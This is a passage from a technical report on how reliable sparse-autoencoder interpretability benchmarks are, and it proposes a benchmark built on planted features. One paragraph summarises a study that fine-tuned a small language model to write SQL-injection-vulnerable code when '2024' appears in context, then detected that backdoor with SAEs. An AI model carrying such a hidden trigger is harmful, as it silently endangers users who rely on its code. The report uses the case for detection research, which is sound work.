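| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

With 10 latents removed, the smallest reliable difference on TPP is larger than the score itself. The pattern is similar on three other SAEs, including ones for GPT-2 and Llama.

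RAVEL's overall score is less stable than its standard deviation of 0.001 suggests. The two scores it averages have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, so their errors must cancel almost exactly. A run that changes the country more often also disturbs the language more often.

These thresholds also don't account for randomness in training. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the scores of one type of SAE trained from five seeds had a standard deviation of 0.004 on sae-probes with one latent and 0.009 on RAVEL. By the same formula, two designs with one training run each would have to differ by about 0.016 on sae-probes and 0.035 on RAVEL, four and nine times the thresholds in the table.

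### Correlation with true recovery

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin ran a second test. He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven sparsity levels, and built synthetic versions of the tasks. A probing task might be to predict whether feature 1,347 is firing, and a TPP task uses four sibling features in place of four professions. He couldn't include automated interpretation or RAVEL because they need real text.

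The table gives rank correlations between each score and the two measures of recovery, MCC for directions and F1 for firing:

| Score | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
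| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | −0.49 |

The probing rows are for single features. When the concept was a logical combination of features, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", the probing score's correlation with MCC rose to 0.87 with 16 latents. TPP correlated more strongly with MCC when the tasks used features too rare to have their own latent, even though a good score should show no relationship in that case.

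Sparse probing comes out best, with two reservations. Probing for single features with 16 latents gave almost every SAE an accuracy above 0.99, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the score hardly separates good SAEs from mediocre ones. The 35 SAEs also differed in sparsity. MCC tends to rise or stay level as L0 grows, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with a higher L0 make better probes. Some of the correlation between probing accuracy and MCC may therefore be due to L0 alone, and correlations at a fixed L0 would be more informative.

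A perfect dictionary, with true directions and exact strengths, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This is probably because a perfect dictionary has only one latent per feature. The test still removes 10 latents, so up to nine of them are unrelated to the spurious concept. Removing 500 makes the problem worse, which would explain the negative correlation.

### Telling SAEs apart during training

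In the third test, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 checkpoints. For each score, he divided the spread between the four SAEs by the jitter between checkpoints. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.6 for RAVEL's overall score and 1.8 for automated interpretation. For TPP and SCR, it was between 1.1 and 3.9, depending on the number of latents removed.

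TPP and SCR also fell during training. TPP measured with 50 or more latents removed fell for all four SAEs, and SCR measured with 10 removed fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. Based on all three tests, Chanin advises against using either score.

The case against TPP is strong, but the case against SCR is weaker at the setting SAEBench used for its rankings. SAEBench removed 20 latents, and SCR still correlated positively with recovery up to that number. A score that falls during training is faulty only if training improves an SAE in every respect. BatchTopK SAEs may absorb more features as they train, in which case their scores should fall. For the Matryoshka SAEs, SCR with 10 latents removed did not fall. Still, a score that ranks a perfect dictionary below imperfect ones cannot settle a close comparison. Without SCR and TPP, the Matryoshka SAE wins on three metrics instead of five.

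A second set of SAEs was closer to what designers usually compare. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many prefixes each training step used, with three seeds per variant. The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only seven of 34 scores. Four of these were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the other three were RAVEL's overall score and the sae-probes scores with one and five latents. For ordinary sparse probing with one latent, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%.

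Rankings of these variants by different scores were also almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four very different SAEs. The variational SAE did better than its baseline on one SAEBench score and worse on another, and a mixed result like this could therefore easily be noise.

### Scores that ignore the atoms

In a smaller version of the tests, Chanin damaged a public SAE in two ways. He shuffled its atoms, so that each latent had the wrong direction, and he replaced its weights with random ones while keeping the number of active latents the same.

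| Score | Trained | Shuffled atoms | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Probing and automated interpretation use only the encoder, so shuffling the atoms does not change their scores. The most reliable score in the suite is therefore not direct evidence of whether a dictionary has the right directions. The random SAE also does much better than guessing, which would score 0.5 on probing.

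### Random baselines in "Sanity Checks"

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues studied random baselines more fully in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They began with synthetic data containing 3,200 features in random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When all features fired equally often, TopK recovered nearly all of them, while the other designs recovered almost none.

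The more realistic version has feature firing rates between about 6% and 0.0003%. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. The features they recovered were almost all among the most frequent.

This failure looks larger when counted in features than in firings, because at these rates the most frequent 7% to 9% of features produce 50% to 59% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% produce about 99%. Still, the explained variance was the same for a dictionary covering about half of the firings as for one covering nearly all of them, so it couldn't show which was better.

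Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench. With 20 active latents, TopK had an MMCS of 0.64 and Matryoshka had the lowest, 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka had the best F1 on the same data, but their main comparison did not include TopK. The two groups also used different scores, so the results don't strictly conflict, but they show that Matryoshka's advantage on known features depends on how researchers test it.

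For the second half of the study, they trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, along with three baselines that keep part of the SAE random:

- The frozen decoder has random atoms that never change. In the best version, these had the same uneven spread as real activations. Training adjusts only the encoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random atoms and lets them move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
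- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the atoms.

The scores for BatchTopK with 160 active latents, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
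| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretation, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and the trained SAE 0.90. About 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, and that current scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

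No single baseline performs as well as the trained SAE on every score, so "match" is too strong. The headline comparison uses the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for RAVEL. There were 30 comparisons per score across models, layers and baselines. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing with one latent and 20 for RAVEL. The remaining comparisons don't show that the SAEs were equal, because each setting had only three seeds.

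The two frozen-decoder baselines are also less random than they sound. Both train their encoders freely, and probing and automated interpretation depend only on the encoder. The soft-frozen baseline also lets each atom rotate up to 37 degrees from its random starting point (a cosine of 0.8), although Shi and colleagues describe the atoms as barely moving. An atom that starts perpendicular to a true feature can reach a cosine of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with it. The best of 73,728 random starts already has a cosine of about 0.1 with the feature and could reach 0.68. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the best atom could reach only about 0.4. Under that limit, the RAVEL score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the score for probing with one latent fell from 0.659 to 0.637. These small drops support the view that the scores depend little on the atoms' exact directions.

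The frozen encoder is the cleanest control for probing. With five latents, it scored 0.118 below the trained SAE, and Chanin's random SAE scored 0.114 below the trained one. Both gaps are about ten times the smallest reliable difference for that score. So training an encoder helps, but the baseline to beat is about 0.74 rather than 0.5.

The RAVEL results for the other two settings, layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, are not very informative. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 on cause and about 1 on isolation, averaging about 0.5. In these settings, trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52, so the trained SAEs hardly worked either.

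This half of the study covers only flat designs. A structured SAE would need its own baselines, because its encoder or loss could raise the scores even with random atoms.

### Supervised probes and steering

Sparse probing compares SAEs with one another, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether SAEs help with classification when ordinary methods are available. They started with five standard methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B, and used validation data to pick the best one for each dataset. Then they repeated the selection with classifiers based on 16 or 128 SAE latents added to the options.

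With plenty of balanced data, the SAE classifier was chosen for 14 of 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The SAE classifiers didn't help with scarce or unbalanced data either. Logistic regression also did better when training labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data. One latent identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly but did not fire on the French translation.

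An earlier positive result for SAE classifiers depended on the baseline. When the SAE classifier could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, it won on 19.6% of datasets against ordinary classifiers that used only the last token. When the ordinary classifiers could also use the whole text, the SAE classifier won on 8.7%. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) adds that the positive and negative studies differ in their classifiers and choice of latents, so their results need not contradict each other.

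A dictionary can lose to a supervised probe even if its features are correct, because the probe can use any direction that fits its labels. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage. On SynthSAEBench, where probes also win, the true features would score perfectly, so the gap there comes from faulty dictionaries. On a real model, nobody can tell whether a dictionary lost because its features are wrong or because even the true features would have lost.

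They also compared eight SAE designs released over about 14 months, with Matryoshka the newest. Newer designs did slightly better when the classifier used 16 latents, but the trend was not statistically significant. In SAEBench, Matryoshka was ahead when the classifier used a single latent. Both results could be right, because splitting a concept across several latents does little harm when the classifier can use 16 of them.

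In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend SAEs on a different task, steering a model's output towards a concept. SAEs had done worse than simple baselines on this task in *AxBench*, which the paper argues was largely because their latents were poorly labelled. Jørgensen and Hansen matched the latents of public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, discarded latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, steering with these latents came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. It still did worse than asking the model to mention the concept.

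The two studies differ in more than label quality. Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts for which the SAE already had a well-matched latent, and they tuned the steering strength for each one, whereas *AxBench* used one strength for all. Their LoRA figure comes from *AxBench* and its original concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests they were easier. The reply therefore gives useful causal evidence that some SAE latents have the effects their labels describe, but it doesn't contradict Kantamneni and colleagues' results on classification. It also can't be used to rank designs, because it tests selected latents rather than whole dictionaries.

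### What a gain says about a structured prior

If a structured SAE beat a flat one with the same L0 on sae-probes with one latent, by more than the variation between training runs, that would show that its individual latents track labelled concepts more closely. It wouldn't show that the SAE's atoms are better directions, because the score doesn't depend on the atoms. A gain on RAVEL would be evidence about the atoms if both SAEs scored well above 0.5, but only for the few kinds of facts in the test.

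Neither gain would show that the assumed structure is present in the model, because none of the eight scores measures relations between latents. If every parent in a finished Tree SAE's list were reassigned at random, without changing the codes or atoms, all eight scores would stay the same.

The scores also suit some priors better than others, whatever the model's features are like. Most labels in sparse probing are general, such as a text's language or topic, which favours designs that protect general latents. If a block of two latents represents the days of the week as a circle, a probe limited to one latent would do badly because neither coordinate alone isolates most of the days, although a linear classifier using both could separate all seven. If a temporal SAE's encoder uses attention, its code for the last token can contain information from earlier tokens that is missing from the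 last token's activation, so it could classify better without describing that activation any better.

A structured prior that shows no gain in probing accuracy hasn't necessarily failed, because a real improvement in feature recovery could easily go undetected. In Chanin's synthetic test, SAEs with clearly different recovery had nearly the same probing accuracy.

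## A design for a benchmark on real activations

If a prior improves recovery but not probing accuracy, researchers can see the improvement only on features they already know. Each source of known features has its own weakness:

| Test | Source of ground truth | Share of features covered | Activations | Relations between features | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data (SynthSAEBench) | the researcher's generator | all | artificial | known | favours a prior that matches the generator |
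| Word-presence networks (BOWS) | words in real articles | all, though the network stores many poorly | from a small compression network | countable | hundreds of features active at once |
| Board games | rules of the game | about 1,000 properties, firings only | natural, from a one-task model | known from the rules | labels may differ from the model's variables |
| Sentences with two names | attributes of the prompt | three attributes | natural, on narrow prompts | known from the template | the researcher's choice of attributes |
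| Sparse Transformer | the model's own neurons | all of one MLP's output | natural text, unusual model | measurable | neurons may mix concepts |
| Compiled programs | source code | every program variable | artificial | known | little superposition |
| Agreement between runs | other dictionaries | latents that recur | natural | unknown | rewards shared errors |
| SAEBench | labelled concepts | a small, unknown share | natural | unknown | ignores relations, and often the atoms |
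| Planted features | directions added to real activations | only the added ones | natural apart from the additions | known | the model does not use them |

Venhoff and colleagues say the usual choice is between toy models and extensive knowledge of a particular task. Planting features requires neither, but it covers only the planted features. The benchmark below therefore combines planted features with interventions on features the model uses. The benchmark is original to this report, and its numbers are calculated, not measured in experiments.

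### Planting features in real activations

A researcher can store activations from a language model and add known directions to some of them:

$$x'_t = x_t + \sum_i z_{i,t}\, g_i .$$

Here $x_t$ is the real activation at token $t$, each $g_i$ is a planted direction of unit length, and the strengths $z_{i,t}$ follow a firing pattern that the researcher chooses. A dictionary trained on $x'_t$ has to find the planted features among thousands of natural ones.

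The closest published tests plant features in artificial activations. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary for several language models, planted 512 concepts in three synthetic models with 256, 192 and 128 dimensions, using five seeds. Forcing each concept to use the same latent in all three models did not reduce recovery, while recovery collapsed in a control without sharing. The shared dictionary also beat separate SAEs, most clearly on the narrowest model. The experiment is a good precedent for testing an assumption on planted features, but its synthetic activations lack the natural background of real ones.

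Suppose the real activations come from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, and let $R$ be their root-mean-square distance from their mean. If an SAE explains 70% of the variance with 40 active latents, each accounts for about $0.0175R^2$ on average. A planted feature of strength $0.13R$ contributes about the same amount, so it is roughly as strong as a typical natural latent. The benchmark would also plant features at half and twice this strength.

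For a test of tree priors, plant 24 trees, eight at each strength. Each tree has one root, three children and nine grandchildren, for a total of 312 features:

1. Let each root fire on a random 2% of tokens.
2. On 60% of those tokens, let one of its three children fire.
3. On 60% of the tokens where a child fires, let one of its three grandchildren fire.
4. Draw every strength separately, with a standard deviation of 25% of its mean.

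On average, 0.94 planted features fire per token and together add about 3% to the variance. Even a grandchild fires 240,000 times in 300 million tokens.

Because of step 4, a joint atom for a parent and its child loses about 3% of their combined squared length. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent, but it no longer reconstructs the planted features perfectly.

To score the result, match planted features to latents one to one by cosine, then compute the F1 of each matched latent on new documents. With 32,768 latents, the best random atom has a cosine of just under 0.10 with a planted direction. Suppose a dictionary suffers full absorption, so that only one latent fires for each active tree and its atom combines all the features present:

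| Level | Frequency of each feature | Cosine | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 2% | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Child | 0.4% | 0.71 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Grandchild | 0.08% | 0.58 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Average over the 13 features | – | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The average F1 is still 0.87 when every root and child latent has lost 60% of its firings, because the nine grandchildren raise the average. The benchmark therefore has to report F1 separately for each level. For designs that assign a parent to each child, it should also report how many planted children have the right parent.

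Cosine alone would miss another failure, in which a latent never fires when its matching feature is present. Shi and colleagues describe a toy study in which 22 features each had an atom with a cosine above 0.90. This failure affected two of those features in a well-trained dictionary and up to 17 in a degraded one.

A supervised probe trained on the planted labels shows which planted features can be read from the activations. Along a random direction, the real activations have a standard deviation of about $R/48$, so a feature of strength $0.13R$ stands out by about six standard deviations. At half strength it stands out by about three, and a simple threshold on the projection would reach an F1 of only about 0.4 for a grandchild. If a trained probe does no better, missing those grandchildren does not count against an SAE.

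Because the planted frequencies are known, the benchmark can also test the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues, which guarantees recovery only for sufficiently common features. Planting the same tree at several frequencies would show how common features must be for recovery in practice, and whether wider dictionaries recover the parents.

Other priors need other firing patterns:

- For a correlated prior, let two features each fire on 2% of tokens and on 1% together, which gives them a correlation of 0.49.
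- For a group prior, plant $s(\cos\theta\, u + \sin\theta\, v)$ with a new angle $\theta$ at each firing. Score the recovered plane, not its individual atoms, and check when the block is active.
- For a temporal prior, let an active feature switch off with probability 1/20 at each token and an inactive one switch on with probability 1/980. It then fires on 2% of tokens, in runs that average 20.

Every prior should run on every pattern. A tree prior that invents parents for temporal features would do so on natural features too.

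### Directions and strengths

Random directions are convenient but probably too easy to find, because most of them overlap little with the directions along which real activations vary most. If the activations have an effective dimension of 100 and the planted directions have the same uneven spread, the background's standard deviation along them is about $R/10$. A feature of strength $0.13R$ then stands out by only 1.3 standard deviations, compared with six for random directions. An encoder can recover some of that separation by learning to read along a direction with less background variance.

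Random directions could be harder for an SAE in other respects, because they remove an advantage it had in BOWS. Words that occurred together in BOWS had overlapping directions, so an atom for one was already close to the other.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) makes its simulated activations more realistic by taking the true directions from a public SAE for Gemma 3 270M. It keeps a subset with pairwise cosines below 0.2 and lets each feature fire independently on 20% of samples. If an SAE atom planted in real activations matches a natural feature, that feature already fires on some tokens, and scoring against the planted labels would count those firings as errors. Planting random mixtures of several atoms would avoid this problem and keep roughly the same spread.

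Some planted features should also share a small subspace, since Gerasimov and colleagues found such features less stable between runs. In their synthetic data, they also subtracted the well-recovered features from the activations and examined the remainders. If the subtracted features were recovered perfectly, the remainders are exactly the missing atoms, so a failure to learn those atoms doesn't mean the activations lack the information.

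The strengths of the planted features should be compared with those of natural concepts. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) take activations with and without a concept and divide the squared distance between the two means by the total variance within the two sets. In a synthetic test with a known direction, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the difference in means matched the true direction. For a planted feature of strength $0.13R$, the ratio is about $0.13^2/2$, or 0.008. A researcher could compute the ratio for labelled concepts at the same layer, such as French text, and plant features whose ratios fall in the same range. The correlation was measured for differences in means and may be weaker for SAEs.

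### Known concepts that the model uses

The language model never learned to use the planted directions, so recovering planted trees shows that a method can find trees planted among natural features, but not that the natural features themselves form trees. The benchmark needs a second part with known concepts that the model's behaviour depends on. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) mentions enforcing a known explanation during training as one way to build benchmarks.

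*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) trained a single concept into the small language model SmolLM2-360M. The fine-tuned model wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection when the context contained "2024" and safe code when it contained "2023". SAEs based on activation differences reached a backdoor isolation score of 0.40, with no false positives in most conditions, while crosscoders mostly scored below 0.02. The experiment fixes the trigger and the behaviour but not the direction the model uses, and with only one concept, there are no relations between concepts to test.

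Researchers could train a small tree of concepts into a model in the same way. The fine-tuning texts would describe an invented animal, the blicket, which comes in three kinds. All blickets glow at night, and each kind eats a different food. The model might memorize the kinds as three unrelated animals, leaving no parent feature to find. To check for this, researchers could introduce a fourth kind of blicket in a prompt and see whether the model predicts that it glows. They would train a control model on texts in which the three animals have nothing in common.

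*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) trains a language model to make its predictions through labelled concepts, each with its own learned embedding. These embeddings provide known directions, which the model uses if the training works. But the model is designed to avoid superposition, so recovering those directions may be much easier than recovering features from an ordinary model.

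Image classifiers provide known directions because the last layer has one weight vector per class. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) finds the dictionary atom that best matches each of these vectors and averages the match scores. On the image model ConvNeXt, a TopK SAE scored 0.17 at every size from 512 to 32,000 atoms. SAEs whose atoms must stay at or near weighted averages of data points reached 0.40. The test may favor that constraint, since averages over images of one class tend to point along the class's weight vector. A language model's output vectors could serve as known directions in its last layer, but they cover only which token comes next.

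### Controls

The first comparison is with a flat SAE of the same width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that a wrong L0 by itself produces wrong features, so the benchmark should run both designs at several values of L0 and compare them at equal L0 and at each design's best setting. L0 has to count every active latent, children as well as parents.

The comparison should also match compute. If the structured SAE takes 50% longer per token, as the Matryoshka SAE did, the flat one should also get a run on 450 million tokens for every 300 million the structured one sees. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also build a "ground-truth SAE" from the known features of their toy model. A version for planted features would fix 312 atoms at the true directions and train the rest. If its loss is higher than the ordinary run's, the objective itself favours wrong atoms, and better optimization won't help.

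The second control keeps the prior but shuffles its structure. This is less simple than it sounds. Suppose a correlated prior assigns the covariance matrix $C$ to latents with random starting weights. Permuting the rows and columns of $C$ then only renames the latents, and training gives the same results on average. Shuffling has an effect only if something ties each latent to a meaning, or if the structure keeps changing:

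| Prior | Shuffled version | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated, starting from a trained SAE's atoms | permute the rows and columns of $C$, but not the atoms | the eigenvalues of $C$ |
| Matryoshka | draw a new order of latents at every step | the prefix sizes |
| Tree | give each child a new random parent at regular intervals | the number of children per parent |
| Group | redraw the blocks at every step | the block size |
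| Temporal | compare each token with one from another document | the weight of the penalty |

If the shuffled version recovers planted features as well as the real one does, the gain comes from extra regularization or capacity, not from the structure. A worse score for the shuffled version doesn't prove that the real structure helped, because constantly changing the structure may itself disrupt training.

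The third control avoids this problem by changing the data instead. Keep the planted directions, strengths and frequencies, but let every feature fire independently. The average number of active features stays the same, while the trees disappear. The quantity of interest is then

$$\big(\text{structured} - \text{flat}\big)_{\text{trees}} - \big(\text{structured} - \text{flat}\big)_{\text{independent}} .$$

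If a prior raises F1 by 0.05 on tree-structured features and by 0.05 on independent features, it improves the SAE, but not because of its assumption about trees. The independent features also provide a test for false structure, because any parent that a design assigns to one of them is wrong.

Each design also needs its own version with frozen random atoms, like the baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

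### Circularity

Many structured priors come from measurements on activations. A researcher might train a flat SAE, record which latents fire together, build $C$ from these records and train a second SAE with that prior. If the benchmark then rewards latents that correlate as $C$ predicts, the second SAE will score higher because its loss trained it to produce those correlations. The flat SAE's mistakes, such as split features, also enter $C$, so the benchmark scores them as correct.

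Held-out data remove part of this problem. If 16,384 unrelated latents each fire on one token in 10,000, a given pair should fire together 0.01 times on average in a sample of a million tokens. But there are 134 million pairs, so about 6,700 of them will fire together at least twice by chance, which is at least 200 times the expected rate. A prior built from the strongest pairs would include many of these chance pairs, and nearly all of them would vanish on new text. The benchmark should therefore use one set of documents to measure the structure, another to train the dictionaries and a third to score them.

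Detecting errors that the flat SAE makes everywhere requires evidence other than how latents fire. If the SAE absorbs "animal" into "elephant" on one set of documents, it will do so on the next, so testing on new text does not expose the error.

### Interventions

An intervention tests whether the model uses a latent. The benchmark removes latent $j$ by replacing the activation $x$ with $x - z_j a_j$, where $a_j$ is the latent's atom, then runs the remaining layers to see how the model's predictions change. Subtracting only the latent's contribution, rather than substituting the SAE's whole reconstruction, keeps reconstruction error from affecting the result.

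Structure in the activations can be real without affecting what the model does. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary that used 593 latents for the direction with the highest variance, although changing that direction had no functional effect after the first token. They also describe a component that held only 6% to 7% of the variance of concept vectors but strongly affected the output. Swapping it for another concept's component put the new concept among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger remainder. The swapping result comes from a self-published report on proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

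*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) has a protocol that would transfer well to language. It selects latents on one part of the data and scores them on held-out events, with fixed rules for each verdict. The removal test uses latents with similar firing rates as controls, because removing a latent that fires often usually does more damage. The reverse test copies in values from a donor event and checks whether the output changes as expected. A language benchmark should also match the controls on the length of the vector removed.

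The benchmark should score detection and intervention separately. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared six ways of finding a direction for a concept chosen in advance, on 15 tasks and ten language models. Methods based on activations detected concepts best, while methods based on gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes, were best at changing the model's behaviour. For most models, choosing SAE latents from the activation before the target word instead of after it worsened detection but improved intervention. The best direction for detecting a known concept may therefore differ from the best direction for intervening on it, so the blicket test should compare atoms with both.

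An intervention tests a relation between latents only if the relation predicts the intervention's effect. Suppose a dictionary lists "labrador" as a child of "dog". On new sentences about labradors, removing the parent should mainly lower the probability of continuations that fit any dog, such as "barked", and removing the child should mainly lower the probability of those specific to the breed. The controls are pairs from a shuffled tree, matched to the dictionary's pairs on firing rates and on how often the two latents fire together. If the dictionary's pairs predict the effects no better than the controls do, its tree describes how the latents fire but not how the model uses them.

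This test could also fail because the dictionary is poor. If "labrador" has absorbed "dog", the parent latent is off in these sentences, so removing it does nothing. The blicket model helps because its behaviour shows, before anyone trains a dictionary, whether a shared concept exists.

### How many training runs

Let a score have a standard deviation $s$ between training runs, and let $g$ be the smallest gap worth detecting. With $n$ runs per arm, the difference between two averages has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level, $g$ must be $1.96 + 0.84$ times this, so

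$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{s^2}{g^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{g^2}.$$

Applied to the published noise figures, this gives:

| Score | Standard deviation | Runs per arm for a gap of 0.01 | Runs per arm for a gap of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.004 | 3 | 11 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.009 | 13 | 51 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent (test noise only) | 0.009 | 13 | 51 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed (test noise only) | 0.022 | 76 | 304 |

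The figures in the last two rows are too low for comparing designs because they leave out the variation between training runs. The formula also treats $s$ as known, and with few runs a t-test needs about one more run per arm. The uncertainty in $s$ matters more. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* notes that with five runs, the true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so the 11 runs in the first row could be as few as 4 or as many as 85.

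Three runs per arm is a common choice, but it is few. By that audit's formula, the difference between two averages of three runs must exceed about $2.3s$ to be significant, not $1.6s$ as its text states. The audit also compared four Matryoshka variants with three seeds each. On nine of 34 scores, the best variant was different for each seed. If the winners were random, this would happen on about 13.

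The comparison between trees and independent features involves four averages instead of two, so it needs twice as many runs per arm, or $31.4\,s^2/g^2$. Pairing can reduce this number, because part of the noise cancels when the structured and flat SAEs share their planted features, data order and starting weights where possible. With a correlation of 0.5 between paired scores, half as many runs are enough.

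Nobody knows $s$ for recovery of planted features, so a pilot has to measure it. In the same audit, an SAE with 32,768 latents took about three hours on one H100 processor for 300 million tokens. At that rate, testing three designs (structured, flat and shuffled) on two kinds of data, with 11 runs for each combination, would take about 200 hours, which is manageable. All three planted strengths can be tested in the same runs, and computing the recovery scores doesn't require running the language model again.

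### Outcomes for and against a prior

The case for a tree prior would be strong if the prior recovered planted roots and children better than the best flat SAE, and if this advantage largely disappeared on independent features. The advantage should hold for directions with the same spread as real activations, at strengths typical of natural concepts. The prior should also recover the blicket tree. On new text from an ordinary model, its parent–child pairs should predict the effects of interventions better than shuffled pairs do.

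Several results would count against it:

- The shuffled version does equally well, so the assumed structure contributes nothing.
- The prior assigns parents to many independent features.
- The gain appears only for random directions or unusually strong features.
- The structured SAE beats a flat one at equal L0, but not when each uses its best L0.
- Its pairs predict interventions no better than shuffled pairs, although it passed the planted test.

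The last result would need the most careful interpretation. It could mean that the prior works and that trees of this kind are rare in the model. The result would be good evidence for this if the prior had found both the blicket tree and most of the trees planted at natural strengths. If the prior had missed the blicket tree, the more likely explanation would be that planted features are easier to recover than features a model learns.
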